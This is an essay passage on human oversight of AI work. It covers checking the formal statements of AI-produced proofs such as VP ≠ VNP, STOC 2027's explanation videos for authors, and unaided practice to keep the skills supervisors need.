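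In November 2026, AI systems proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of enormously many products. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can calculate it quickly. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions.

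Lean's kernel confirms that such a proof establishes the statement in the file. People still have to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. They need to check, for example, which numbers it covers, because in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. They also need to check how the file defines a fast calculation. If the definition allowed only as many steps as the square of the table's size, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a much weaker theorem. Finally, they should check the unproved assumptions behind the theorem, which Lean can list.

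The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people have only a small amount of text to read very carefully. A mistake in that text would be easy to miss, because everything that followed would be correct.

Few everyday questions can be stated exactly enough for a program to check the answer. A program can check that an invoice adds up or that a timetable never puts two classes in one room. But no one can write a formal definition of a fair reply to a tenant's complaint, so a person has to read the reply to judge it.

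### Asking people to explain their work

People can now submit a correct proof that they do not understand. They may not be able to tell whether it answers the question they meant to ask, or to adapt it to the next problem. The programme committee of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

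Every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which one of the authors explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public, with the authors' names on them. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

The video is a weaker test of understanding than a conversation, but better than nothing. An author has to present the argument in public, where colleagues can see if her account is muddled. But she can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask why the third step needs the second assumption. Even if she understands the argument, that is little evidence that her coauthors do. In *How Will We Judge?*, a blog post from November 2026, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a related proposal from a group of theory faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards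 and to test how well the candidate understands them. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, but interviews take far more time per paper than videos.

Even the videos take a lot of time to watch. The conference publicly listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, far more than at either of the two previous conferences. If each video lasted 15 minutes, watching them all once would take more than 400 hours. The conference has not yet taken place, and its organisers call the rules experimental. They could test whether the videos work by questioning a random sample of authors and checking whether reviewers had correctly identified those who did not understand their papers.

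### Practice without the tool

Bainbridge's argument suggests that people who supervise a system should regularly do the work without it. In the earlier example, as the insurance assessor's skill faded, her accuracy fell from 85% to 70% alone and from 93.2% to 90.2% with the system. If she had handled one claim in twenty without the system, and this had preserved all her skill, her overall accuracy would now be 92.8%. If it had preserved none, her overall accuracy would be 89.2%, because she would do worse on the claims she handled alone. To improve her overall accuracy, the practice would have to prevent a little over a quarter of the decline.

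She can avoid most of this loss by deciding those claims herself and then looking at the system's answer before sending anything out. This applies the "decide first" design of Buçinca and colleagues to 5% of claims instead of all of them, so only those claims take extra time. If someone investigates the disagreements, the firm can also estimate how often she and the system are wrong.

Nobody knows whether practising unaided on one case in twenty is enough, or whether such practice helps people keep catching errors at all. The Polish doctors regularly worked without their colonoscopy tool and still found fewer adenomas unaided than before it was introduced, though the tool may not be the cause. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, so an assessor might keep her skill and still fail to check the system's output.

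The content of the practice probably matters too. The copilots of Flight 447 had rehearsed a loss of speed readings, but from a script they knew. Emergency practice should therefore include unexpected faults.

The missing evidence is a trial that randomly assigns people to regular practice or no practice and compares how many of the system's real errors they catch. It would have to run for months and include enough errors to compare the groups. The researchers would also need to switch the system off without warning on at least one day.
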